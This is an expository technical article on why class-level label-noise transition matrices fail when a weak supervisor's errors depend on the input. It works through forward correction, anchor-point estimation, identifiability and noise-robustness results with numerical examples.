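# Why class-level noise models miss the input-dependent errors of weak supervisors

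## What a class-level noise model assumes about a weak supervisor

A common correction for label noise, or wrong labels in a classifier's training data, starts from a table of error rates that lists how often members of each class receive each possible label. The table treats the errors within a class as random. That is a strong assumption about a weak supervisor, a model or person whose imperfect labels are used to train another model, because a model's mistakes may fall mostly on one kind of input.

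Suppose a small language model labels product reviews as positive or negative. Of 10,000 reviews that are really negative, 9,000 state the complaint plainly and 1,000 are sarcastic. The model mislabels 2% of the plain ones (180 reviews) and 72% of the sarcastic ones (720 reviews), so its error rate on negative reviews is 9%. Someone who knew only that overall rate would expect about 90 wrong labels among the sarcastic reviews, an eighth of the real number.

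The strong student is the more capable model that learns from the weak supervisor's labels. Those labels are called weak labels, whether they are right or wrong. The clean label is the correct one, and the people who run the training know it for few inputs or none. The terms for the two models come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which also examines how far students imitate their supervisors' mistakes. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the weak supervisor is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labels pictures for a much later vision transformer trained with a method called DINO.

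The hope is that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), this includes correctly labelling inputs on which the supervisor was uncertain or wrong. In the review example, the student would have to recognise sarcasm that the small model missed, even though most of its training labels for sarcastic reviews are wrong.

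### Three models of label noise

A transition matrix T has one row and one column per class. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an input of true class i receives label j, so each row sums to one and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) puts the true classes in the rows, while *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) puts them in the columns. From here on, rows are true classes, so formulas written the other way need transposing.

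Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, distinguish three main noise models, each more general than the last:

- With a constant flip rate, every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, whatever the class and whatever the input. The usual name is random classification noise.
- Under class-conditional noise, the chance of each error depends on the true class, and one matrix T holds for every input.
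- Under input-dependent noise, the matrix is a function T(x) of the input x. Most papers call this instance-dependent noise.

Write y for the clean label and ỹ for the weak label. The class-conditional assumption, in the form that Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, give it, is that for every input x

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i) = Tᵢⱼ.

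The assumption means that once the true class is known, the input carries no further information about which label the weak supervisor will assign. Error rates can still differ between classes. A supervisor that mislabels 10% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones satisfies the assumption, provided the 40% applies equally to plain and sarcastic complaints. The small model above violates it, because 2% and 72% are both error rates for the same class. Yang and colleagues give a general reason to expect such violations: an input that is of poor quality or contains little information may be more likely to be mislabeled.

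A class-level noise model assumes that the average error rates in T for each class also hold at each input. Measuring T does not test this assumption. Given enough clean labels, a confusion matrix for any supervisor will show the correct averages for each class, even if the error rates vary between inputs within a class.

Taken literally, that claim is false of nearly every model used as a supervisor. If a classifier always gives the same input the same label, its T(x) contains only zeros and ones. Class-conditional noise is therefore only an approximation. It works well when the errors within a class are unrelated to anything the student can detect in the input, and poorly when they cluster on a recognisable feature such as sarcasm.

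### Forward correction, and a case where it succeeds

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, worked out how to use T when training a neural network. Their method concerns the class posterior, the probability of each class given the input. The clean posterior p(x) refers to true classes, and the noisy posterior p̃(x) refers to the labels that the supervisor hands out. Summing over the possible true classes gives

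P(ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) · P(y = i | x).

The class-conditional assumption lets Tᵢⱼ replace the first factor on the right, for every x. In matrix form the equation then reads

p̃(x) = Tᵀ p(x).

A student trained on weak labels without correction learns p̃(x). Forward correction instead treats the student's output q(x) as an estimate of the clean posterior, multiplies it by Tᵀ, and compares the product with the weak label in the loss. With cross-entropy, the loss on an example with weak label j is −log Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ qᵢ(x). After training, T is discarded and q(x) is used directly.

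Consider a supervisor with these error rates, which hold for every kind of review:

| True class | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose 1,000 lukewarm reviews are so alike that the student cannot tell them apart, and 300 are positive and 700 negative. The supervisor labels 270 of the positive reviews and 280 of the negative ones as positive, which gives 550 positive labels and 450 negative. A student trained on these labels without correction learns a probability of 0.55 for "positive", so it labels every review positive and misclassifies the 700 negative ones.

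Forward correction converts the student's probability q for "positive" to 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.5q. This matches the observed 0.55 only at q = 0.3, the true share of positives among the lukewarm reviews, so the student now calls these reviews negative without having seen any clean labels. The calculation works because the supervisor mislabels 10% of positive and 40% of negative lukewarm reviews, the same rates as on other reviews. If its rates on lukewarm reviews were different, the same arithmetic would give the wrong share.

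Correction matters for the decision here because the two classes have unequal error rates. If every label had the same probability of being flipped, and that probability were below one half, the more probable class would remain so after the flips, and correction would change only the probabilities.

Patrini and colleagues proved in general that the model that minimises the corrected loss on noisy data also minimises the ordinary loss on clean data, provided that T is invertible and the loss belongs to a family that includes cross-entropy and squared error. T must be invertible because, if two of its rows were identical, the noisy labels could not distinguish those two classes. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior. Their paper also gives a "backward" correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of T to get an unbiased estimate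 of the clean loss, but forward correction usually did better in the experiments.

Most of those experiments used artificial noise drawn from a T the researchers chose, so the assumption held by construction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they flipped labels in five of the classes with probability 0.6, each to a similar class, such as truck to automobile, cat to dog and dog to cat. A 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy without correction and 87.6% with forward correction using the true T. The same network trained on the unflipped labels reached 90.1%.

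The gain was far smaller on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images whose label errors were not added artificially. With T estimated from 50,000 images that had both a curated and a noisy label, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.94% to 69.84%. The smaller gain could mean that the assumption fails on Clothing1M, or only that the noise there reduces accuracy less than a 60% flip does. The large gains, however, came from noise that fits the assumption exactly.

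Patrini and colleagues call class-conditional noise an approximation. They expect it to be useful for fine-grained classes, such as dog breeds or bird species, which a non-expert may confuse regardless of the picture.

### Estimating the table from anchor points

The review example assumed that T was known. In practice someone has to estimate it, often from weak labels alone, and the standard method relies on anchor points. An anchor point for class i is an input x for which P(y = i | x) = 1. The clean posterior p(x) there has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the noisy posterior Tᵀp(x) equals row i of T. The noisy posteriors at one anchor point per class therefore determine the whole matrix.

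Patrini and colleagues turned this into a procedure that needs no clean labels:

1. Train a network on the weak labels, so that its outputs estimate the noisy posterior.
2. For each class i, find the input to which the network gives the highest probability of label i, and treat it as the anchor point. In most of their experiments they took the 97th percentile instead of the maximum.
3. Copy the network's output at that input into row i of T.
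4. Train again with the corrected loss.

The procedure shows how strong the assumption is. For the supervisor in the table above, an anchor point for the negative class is a review that nobody could read as praise, yet the model has to give it a 40% chance of being labeled "positive". The procedure then applies the error rates estimated from the clearest examples of a class to all the others.

Estimating T is error-prone even when the assumption holds. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, using an estimated T instead of the true one lowered the accuracy of forward correction from 87.6% to 77.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and few images in each, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 15.9%, slightly worse than with no correction (17.1%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overconfidence of neural networks, whose outputs after training on noisy labels are often more extreme than the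 noisy posterior can be. They also point out that T and the clean posterior cannot be separated without a further condition. A student that predicts the noisy labels perfectly, paired with an identity matrix for T, which means no noise, fits the data as well as the true pair does. Their method assumes that anchor points exist but does not try to find them. It estimates T and the clean posterior together, favouring solutions in which the predictions for different inputs are far apart.

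In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) replace the single point with a group of inputs. For each class, they learn a rule that accepts at least a fraction γ of the inputs and as few as possible that carry any other label. They use the label frequencies in the accepted group to estimate that class's error rates. With n examples, the error of the estimate is at most a bias term, which is small if the accepted group is nearly pure, plus a term of order 1/√(γn). They describe this as the first finite-sample guarantee for estimates of T.

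### Why one table per supervisor is attractive

A transition matrix for K classes has K(K − 1) free entries, which is 2 for two classes, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred, no matter how varied the inputs are. An input-dependent model needs a separate matrix for every input. Yang and colleagues note that existing methods for estimating such a model all rely on extra assumptions, such as an upper bound on the noise rate or the availability of additional information.

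A class-level noise model has few parameters, so estimating them takes relatively little data. If a supervisor's error rate on a class is 10%, checking 400 randomly chosen members of the class by hand gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Measuring how the rate varies across kinds of input would take a sample of roughly that size for each kind, and someone would first have to know which kinds to check.

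Li and Yu warn that even the full table often overfits small datasets, and they describe two reduced versions. The first has K parameters, one accuracy per class, and spreads the errors evenly over the other labels. The second has a single accuracy for all classes, which amounts to a constant flip rate.

### From patient records to neural networks

Tables of this kind predate their use in deep learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of observers who compile patient records when the patient's true response is not available. In its model, each observer has a confusion matrix, the same object as T, and several observers judge the same patient. The estimation alternates between inferring the probable true categories from the observers' answers and the current matrices, and re-estimating the matrices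 from those inferred categories. Later versions often start from a majority vote.

Comparing observers also requires their answers to be independent of one another given the true class, which Ibrahim and colleagues identify as the model's key assumption. This differs from independence of the input, but the two can fail together, since an input that is hard for every observer produces matching errors. A single weak supervisor can't be compared with others, so the model depends entirely on independence of the input.

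In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier and an annotator model together. They applied the method to cancer diagnosis from medical images, with radiologists as the annotators. In their model, each radiologist has one probability of recognising a malignant region and another of recognising a benign one, and neither depends on the image. They stated that this means each radiologist performs consistently across subgroups of the data, but conceded in a footnote that this is "not entirely true", because some radiologists are especially good at detecting certain kinds of lesion.

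Research on classification with noisy labels also arrived at these tables. Li and Yu match the single-accuracy model to the random classification noise that Angluin and Laird studied in 1988, and the model with one accuracy per class to the class-conditional noise that Natarajan and colleagues studied in 2013. Annotators were also no longer only people. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system that builds training sets from labelling functions, likens each function to a crowd worker whose accuracy may depend on the class but not on the data point. Ibrahim and colleagues include pretrained models among the possible annotators. The idea was nearly forty years old when Patrini and colleagues put T inside the loss of a deep network.

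Researchers who use the class-level assumption have rarely taken it as literally true. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls Dawid and Skene's model both a simplified version of reality and a workhorse. Some extensions, such as the one in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024), give each item its own difficulty. According to de Juan and colleagues, class-conditional noise is still the standard assumption for estimating T and has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from input to input.

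## What class-level correction does when errors depend on the input

Suppose a supervisor sorts inputs into two equally common classes, positive and negative, and every input clearly belongs to one of them. The supervisor mislabels 5% of the easy inputs, which make up 80% of the total. It mislabels 65% of the other 20%, which share a feature that the student can recognise. Neither rate depends on the class. The average error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.17, so a transition matrix measured on a large clean sample would have 0.83 on its diagonal and 0.17 elsewhere.

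Let p be the clean posterior of an input's true class and p̃ the noisy posterior of that same class. With this matrix, p̃ = 0.83p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.66p, and solving for p gives the correction

p = (p̃ − 0.17) / 0.66.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all inputs | 80% | 20% |
| Clean posterior of the true class | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy posterior of the true class | 0.95 | 0.35 |
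| Corrected with the average rate (17%) | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| Corrected with the region's own rate | 1 | 1 |

On the hard inputs, correction moves the estimate from 0.35 to 0.27, further from the true value of 1. The matrix sets the error rate at 17%, but 65% of these labels are wrong, and the excess is counted as evidence for the other class. On the easy inputs, correction gives 1.18, which is not a valid probability. This happens because 95% of the easy inputs carry the same label, which would be impossible if the supervisor mislabelled 17% of each class everywhere.

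The two mistakes cancel on average (0.8 × 1.18 + 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 1) because a matrix with the correct averages produces correct results for the dataset as a whole, such as the number of positive inputs. A check on the totals would therefore miss both mistakes.

Forward correction hides the impossible value because the student's output is always a probability between 0 and 1, which Patrini and colleagues count in its favour. On an easy input, the student's best answer is 1, which is right, but the matrix converts it to 0.83, short of the observed 0.95. The misfit shows up only in the training loss, which averages 0.27 on easy inputs, compared with 0.20 for a prediction of 0.95. On the hard inputs, the student is wrong, but an output of 0.27 fits the weak labels perfectly, so the loss gives no warning of the error.

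Impossible corrected values don't always mean that errors depend on the input, because the overconfident networks that Zhang and colleagues describe can also produce them when the noise is class-conditional. Counting labels is a safer check. For example, if 95% of a large group of similar inputs carry the same weak label, a supervisor that mislabels 17% of each class at random did not produce those labels.

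### One threshold for all inputs

The same thing happens with any two-class matrix. Let a be the probability, according to the matrix, that the supervisor labels a positive input negative, and b the probability that it labels a negative input positive. From here on, p(x) and p̃(x) are the clean and noisy posteriors of the positive class. Then

p̃(x) = (1 − a) p(x) + b (1 − p(x)) = b + (1 − a − b) p(x),

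and correction computes

p(x) = (p̃(x) − b) / (1 − a − b).

Since a and b do not depend on x, correction applies one function to the noisy posterior of every input. The function is increasing whenever a + b < 1, which means that a positive label is more common among positive inputs than among negative ones. The corrected posterior exceeds one half exactly when

p̃(x) > (1 + b − a) / 2.

So class-level correction amounts to moving the decision threshold from one half to (1 + b − a)/2. For the supervisor of the lukewarm reviews, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the new threshold is 0.65. Those reviews had a noisy posterior of 0.55, so their classification changes from positive to negative. When the two error rates are equal, the threshold stays at one half and correction changes no decisions.

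An increasing function also can't reorder inputs, so if one input has a higher noisy posterior than another, it has a higher corrected posterior too. Forward correction with a student flexible enough to fit every input gives the same function cut off at 0 and 1, which can create ties but can't reverse the order of two inputs.

In the two-region example, reordering is what the student needs:

| Inputs | Noisy posterior of "positive" | Correct decision |
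|---|---|---|
| Easy negatives | 0.05 | negative |
| Hard positives | 0.35 | positive |
| Hard negatives | 0.65 | negative |
| Easy positives | 0.95 | positive |

No threshold separates the second and fourth rows from the first and third. At a threshold of one half, with or without correction, the student gets every easy input right and every hard input wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. The supervisor scores 83% because it labels 35% of the hard inputs correctly. With a threshold of 0.2, the student would call all the hard inputs positive and reach 90%. But correction would produce that threshold only if the matrix described a supervisor that mislabels positives far more often than negatives, and this supervisor does not.

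Correction can also make right decisions wrong when the class rates differ. Suppose the matrix again has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, but on one group of reviews the supervisor errs only 5% of the time on either class. If 60% of the group is positive and the student cannot tell its members apart, the noisy posterior is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. An uncorrected student labels the group positive, which is the best it can do. Correction lowers 0.59 to 0.38, so the student labels the group negative.

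### What anchor points measure

The 17% error rate used so far comes from clean labels. The anchor-point procedure would estimate 5% instead, because the anchor points it picks in the two-region example are easy inputs, where the noisy posterior is 0.95. Using the 97th percentile instead of the maximum makes no difference, because easy positives are 40% of the data. A 5% error rate would mean 500 errors in 10,000 weak labels, 100 of them on the 2,000 hard inputs. There are actually 1,700 errors, 1,300 of them on hard inputs.

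With this matrix the correction is (p̃ − 0.05)/0.90, which gives the true class a posterior of 1 on easy inputs and 0.33 on hard ones. The impossible value and the misfit in the training loss both disappear. The matrix and the corrected posteriors together reproduce the weak labels exactly, but they imply that the hard inputs are ambiguous and that the supervisor labelled them almost perfectly. Weak labels alone cannot rule out this interpretation, which is the subject of the next section.

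In this symmetric example, the understated rate changes no decisions, but it would matter more for the small model that misses sarcasm. Anchor points for the negative class would be plain complaints, so the matrix would apply their 2% error rate to sarcastic complaints too.

De Juan and colleagues replace single anchor points with groups of inputs, which would also tend to be easy ones. In their main experiments, a group could be as small as 1% of the inputs used for the estimate. In the two-region example, such a group consists of easy inputs, so the estimate is again 5%. Their guarantee does not cover this error because it assumes one matrix for all inputs.

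They also advise on how large the group should be. As it grows, the share of the target label stays level and then drops, which they interpret as the point where members of other classes begin to enter. The two-region example would produce the same curve, so the curve would not reveal that the error rate varies. The share of positive labels would stay at 95% until the group held all the easy positives, and then fall as hard negatives came in, because the supervisor labels 65% of those positive.

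### A model's flip rate is an average over inputs

The rates of 5% and 65% need interpretation when the supervisor is a model. If the model always gives the same input the same label, T(x) contains only zeros and ones, so in the two-class notation one of a(x) and b(x) is 1 and the other is 0.

A flip rate of 65% on hard inputs then means that the supervisor mislabels 1,300 out of 2,000 hard inputs, and would mislabel the same 1,300 if it labeled them again. (A language model that samples its answers, by contrast, can give one input several labels.) The rate depends on how the inputs are grouped. A finer feature might divide the hard region into a part where the supervisor is always wrong and a part where it is always right.

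If the student can detect that finer feature, it may reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, including the errors, and score 83%. If it can detect only that an input is hard, it learns that 35% of such inputs get the right label, predicts the majority label, which is wrong for these inputs, and scores 80%. The noisy posterior in the formulas above is the frequency of a weak label among inputs that the student treats as alike, so it depends on the student as well as the supervisor. A later section discusses how finely real students distinguish inputs.

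### When input-dependent noise is harmless

The example was built to go wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that much input-dependent noise does no damage to the final classifier. They consider two classes and let the flip probability f(x) vary with the input in any way, provided that it is the same for both classes at each input and always below one half. Putting a = b = f(x) into the equation for the noisy posterior and subtracting one half from both sides gives

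p̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) (p(x) − ½).

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so the clean and noisy posteriors are on the same side of one half. The best classifier for the weak labels is therefore also the best for the clean ones, and a student that learns this classifier needs no correction and no estimate of f.

Their result also covers imperfect students. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate. If f(x) never goes above ρ, the excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the excess error on weak labels. This factor is 1.1 for ρ = 0.05 and 10 for ρ = 0.45. When noise is near one half, the best classifier is still the same, but the student must fit the weak labels much more closely to guarantee a given excess error on clean labels.

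Menon and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They flipped labels more often the closer a digit lay to the line separating the two classes, but never with a probability above one half. With 30% of the labels flipped, an ordinary least-squares classifier that ignored the noise still reached 94.5% accuracy on clean test labels. With 39% flipped, its accuracy fell to 82.6%, while Isotron, an algorithm that learns an increasing function of a linear score, reached 87.7%. Neither method needs to know the flip probabilities.

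The protection applies only when the decision threshold is one half. Someone who thinks missing a positive is worse than a false alarm might flag every input whose probability of being positive exceeds 0.2. Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold t on the clean posterior corresponds to a cutoff of t + f(x)(1 − 2t) on the noisy posterior, where f(x) is the supervisor's error rate on input x. With t = 0.2, the cutoff should be 0.23 where the supervisor errs 5% of the time and 0.44 where it errs 40% of the time, but a class-level matrix gives the same cutoff for both.

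Input-dependent noise can also rank inputs in the wrong order. An input with a clean posterior of 0.9 and a flip rate of 40% has a noisy posterior of 0.58. Another with a clean posterior of 0.7 and a flip rate of 5% has a noisy posterior of 0.68, so the input less likely to be positive ranks higher. Menon and colleagues show that noise preserves the ranking if it is highest where the true class is most uncertain and decreases as the class becomes clearer, with a further condition on how the two classes' flip rates differ. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotators. The model does not describe a supervisor that fails on inputs whose class is obvious to others, such as plainly sarcastic reviews.

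Their theorems also assume that a(x) + b(x) < 1 at every input. The sum is 1.3 on the hard inputs of the two-region example, so the assumption fails there. For a model with deterministic labels, the sum is exactly 1 at each individual input, so the theorems can apply only to groups of inputs that the student does not tell apart.

### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, whose subtitle is "Ignorance Is Bliss", extend the argument to any number of classes and ask what happens when the condition fails on part of the data. They measure how much of the clean signal survives in the weak labels at each input. For two classes, their relative signal strength is

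(p̃(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½),

or zero if this is negative. It is 0.9 on the easy inputs of the two-region example and zero on the hard ones. With more classes, the definition compares the lead of the most probable class over each other class, before and after the noise, and takes the smallest ratio. If an input certainly belongs to class 2 and the weak labels are class 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the strength is 0.3. As long as there are no ties, the strength is positive wherever the best clean and the best noisy classifier agree.

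Now suppose that the strength exceeds some number κ on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that a student that fits n weak labels as if they were clean has an expected excess error of at most about

ε + (1/κ) √(V/n),

up to logarithmic factors and a constant. V measures the flexibility of the set of classifiers the student can choose from, which must include the best classifier for the weak labels. The second term vanishes with enough data and the first does not.

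They also prove that no learning algorithm that uses only weak labels can guarantee much lower excess error. For K classes, the worst-case excess error of any such algorithm is at least (1 − 1/K)ε plus a term of order 1/(κ√n). The proof uses a deterministic labeller, like a model, and an input with probability ε that it always labels as class 1, though the true class could be any of the K. The label gives no information about the true class of that input, so the algorithm can only guess, and it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

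In the two-region example, ε is 0.2. With unlimited data, the theorem limits the excess error of a student that ignores the noise to at most 20%, and the student reaches that limit. The lower bound is 10%, which is what random guessing on the hard inputs would give. Zhu and colleagues say the gap exists because the learner in their lower bound knows which region is bad, whereas a student that ignores the noise does not.

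This is a worst-case guarantee, and forward correction can still help. Correction with the right matrix fixed the decision on the lukewarm reviews, even though the relative signal strength there is zero and those reviews count towards ε. The theorem covers every kind of noise that could occur in such a region, so an algorithm that assumes class-conditional noise can beat the bound, but it has this advantage only when the assumption is correct.

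Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to noise if the noise leaves the most probable class unchanged at every input. When the input always determines the true class, immunity only requires that the right label be more probable than each wrong one. When classes may overlap in any way, immunity has a much stricter condition. At each input, all classes must have the same error rate and the errors must be spread evenly over the wrong labels, though the rate may vary from input to input. Lukewarm reviews break this stricter condition because negative ones are mislabelled four times as often as positive ones.

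### What the experiments support

With ten classes and evenly spread errors, immunity to label errors holds until 90% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network scored 91% with 80% of the training labels wrong, 85% with 85% wrong, and 9% with 90% wrong.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained from scratch do not behave like this, because such networks memorise wrong labels. Their practical method is to take features from a model trained without labels and fit only a linear classifier to the weak labels. They tried it on CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. In its worst set of labels, 40% are wrong. With features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, the linear classifier reached 95.7% accuracy on that set, compared with 99.3%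 with clean labels. With a smaller version of DINOv2, fine-tuning the whole network instead of fitting only the last layer reduced accuracy on the same labels from 91.1% to 67.4%.

The recipe beat the four leading methods it was compared with on four of the five CIFAR-10N label sets. On CIFAR-100N, which has a hundred classes, it scored 83.2%, against 73.8% for the next best method. Most of that advantage came from the features. With features from a network trained only on unlabelled CIFAR images, the same recipe scored 87.8% on the worst labels, below all four other methods. The drop in accuracy caused by the noise is more informative than the ranking, and it was under five points with either set of features. None of these comparisons on shared features included forward correction, so they do not show whether a transition matrix would have helped.

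Zhu and colleagues also estimated how often the deciding condition fails for these annotators. They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the worst labels, and used their predictions to estimate the posteriors. They conjecture that the best clean and noisy decisions differ on at most 4% of the inputs, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. The true share could be higher, because a linear classifier might miss a small cluster of errors, but the figure is consistent with the small loss of accuracy. These errors were made by people, and a single model may err more consistently.

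A further test used CIFAR-10 with artificial input-dependent noise, generated by a published recipe. The linear classifier scored 98.2% with 30% of the labels wrong, 93.4% with 40% and 74.7% with 50%. The method published with the recipe, which estimates a matrix for each input, did worse at every noise level. Even with only 10% of the labels wrong, it scored 79.0%, compared with 99.1% for the linear classifier. A gap that large under light noise is probably due to weaker features. The linear classifier's accuracy fell steeply between 40% and 50% noise, as one would expect if wrong labels began to outnumber right ones on many inputs at about that point.

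The evidence that class-level correction works in practice when noise varies with the input is limited. De Juan and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Label Noise*, support this claim by citing two papers from 2021 and 2023, but their own experiments do not test it. They drew all the noise from fixed matrices on four datasets and measured how close the estimated matrix came to the true one, without training a corrected classifier. On a dataset of letters with 20% of the labels flipped evenly, their two algorithms cut the average error per entry from 0.044 with anchor points to 0.005 and 0.006. This is a large improvement in estimating a fixed matrix, but it doesn't show how well correction works when no single matrix describes the noise. Patrini and colleagues left open whether forward correction could accommodate noise that depends on the input.

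### The deciding condition

For two clearly separated classes, a student with enough data will find the best classifier however much the errors vary between inputs, unless it can recognise some inputs on which the weak label is wrong more often than right. The student learns the wrong answer for those inputs, and class-level correction cannot reverse it without also reversing decisions elsewhere.

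With more than two classes, errors do lasting harm when a particular wrong label is more common than the right one. A supervisor that is wrong on 65% of some group does no lasting harm if it spreads its errors evenly over nine other classes, because each then receives about 7% of the labels and the true class receives 35%. If it mislabels dogs only as cats, an error rate just above one half is enough. Where the true classes overlap, unequal error rates well below one half can change the decision, as they did for the lukewarm reviews. Class-level correction can repair that if the rates in the matrix hold for those inputs.

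The average error rate is a poor guide to how much a supervisor's errors harm its student. The supervisor in the two-region example is wrong on 17% of inputs, and its errors make its student misclassify 20% of them. Annotators were wrong on 40% of CIFAR-10N images, but their errors made their student misclassify only about 4%. The small model that labels reviews fails the condition because it mislabels 72% of sarcastic complaints. If it mislabelled 45% of them, its errors would still be concentrated on sarcasm and still violate the class-conditional assumption, but most of its labels for these complaints would be correct, so a student that recognised sarcasm could learn that such reviews are negative.

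## Why noisy labels alone do not reveal input-dependent noise

The weak labels in the two-region example have two possible explanations. Either the supervisor mislabels 65% of the hard inputs, or those inputs are ambiguous and the supervisor almost never errs. Statisticians call the parameters of a model identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of the data. Here the parameters are T(x) and the clean posterior p(x), and the data are inputs with weak labels. If two settings of the parameters produce the same distribution, collecting more inputs with weak labels cannot show which setting is correct.

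### Two worlds with the same weak labels

Suppose 5% of product reviews contain the phrase "just great". A small model labels all of these positive and labels every other review correctly. In world A, the people who write "just great" are sincere, so every weak label is right and T(x) is the identity matrix everywhere. In world B, they are sarcastic, and all of these reviews are negative. T(x) is still the identity on other reviews, but on these the true label "negative" becomes the weak label "positive" with probability 1.

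The reviews and the weak labels are the same in both worlds, so a training method that uses only these produces the same student in both. If that student classifies a share s of the "just great" reviews as positive, it is wrong on 1 − s of them in world A and on s in world B. The two error rates sum to 1, so in at least one world the student misclassifies at least half of these reviews, which is at least 2.5% of all reviews. More weak labels would not change this, but one clean label for a "just great" review would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

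Zhu and colleagues prove their lower bound with a similar construction. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) similarly show that without clean samples or strong assumptions, no method can rule out an error proportional to the average noise rate.

The ambiguity arises even when there are no inputs that the supervisor always gets wrong. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, consider an input that receives the label "positive" with probability 0.7. The input could be certainly positive, with a 30% error rate on both classes, or it could be positive with probability 0.7, with error rates of 10% on positives and 23.3% on negatives, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7. Any clean posterior fits any weak labels, because if every row of T(x) equals the noisy posterior p̃(x), then T(x)ᵀp(x) = p̃(x)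 whatever p(x) is.

A class-level model assumes that every negative review is equally likely to be mislabeled. It therefore excludes world B, because a supervisor that labels all other negative reviews correctly could not mislabel these. Only the assumption rules out world B, since the data would look the same if it were false. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also points out that, even under this assumption, the noise rates are not identifiable from single labels without further structure.

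Even knowing that input-dependent errors are rare would not reveal them from noisy labels alone. In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024) study a supervisor with one ordinary confusion matrix and occasional departures from it. They show that the identity matrix, paired with the noisy posterior, still fits a single supervisor's labels perfectly. This solution contains no departures, so it satisfies any limit on their number.

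### Bounds on the flip rates

*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Jiacheng Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the chance a(x) of mislabelling a positive input is at most a_max and the chance b(x) of mislabelling a negative input is at most b_max, where both limits are below 1. It also assumes that a(x) + b(x) < 1 at every input. The bound on b(x) rules out world B, where b(x) = 1 on the "just great" reviews.

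If p(x) is at least one half, then the noisy posterior b(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) p(x) is at least (1 − a(x) + b(x))/2, which is at least (1 − a_max)/2. So if the noisy posterior is below (1 − a_max)/2, "negative" is the better answer. By the same reasoning, if it is above (1 + b_max)/2, "positive" is the better answer.

This yields the best label for some inputs but not T(x), and it yields no label when the noisy posterior falls between the cutoffs. For the lukewarm reviews, with a_max = 0.1 and b_max = 0.4, the cutoffs are 0.45 and 0.70, and the noisy posterior of 0.55 lies between them. The method therefore needs some clean labels, which Cheng, Liu and colleagues get by having people label some randomly chosen inputs from this middle band. Because these hand-labelled examples are so few, they reweight the training examples.

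It also needs bounds that hold on the worst inputs. Someone who knew that the supervisor in the two-region example errs 17% of the time might set both bounds at 20%, which gives cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. The hard positives have a noisy posterior of 0.35 and the hard negatives 0.65, so the procedure would certify the wrong class for every hard input. Bounds of 65% would hold, but the cutoffs would then be 0.175 and 0.825, and no hard input would get a label.

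The condition on the sum is still in use, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes it at every input. As noted earlier, the condition can hold only for groups of inputs when a model's labels are deterministic. The same is true of a language model that samples its answers, because for a given input it gives the label "positive" with the same probability whichever class is the true one.

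### Anchor points and error modes

Under class-conditional noise, all inputs share the same matrix T, so one anchor point per class reveals the whole matrix. When T varies with the input, an anchor point for class i reveals row i only at that input. Anchor points are also harder to recognise. In world B, the "just great" reviews are anchor points for the negative class, but their weak labels make them look like perfect anchor points for the positive class.

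*MIND* (Ren, 2026) shares information across inputs by assuming a limited number of error modes, such as confusion at the edges of objects. Each mode k has its own matrix T⁽ᵏ⁾, and T(x) is an average of these matrices with weights that depend on x. Ren also assumes that each mode has a region of feature space where it operates alone, and that its matrix is diagonally dominant, which means that a correct label is at least as likely as all wrong labels together. If the matrices also have full rank, then by the paper's theorem the matrices and weights are unique up to the numbering of the modes.

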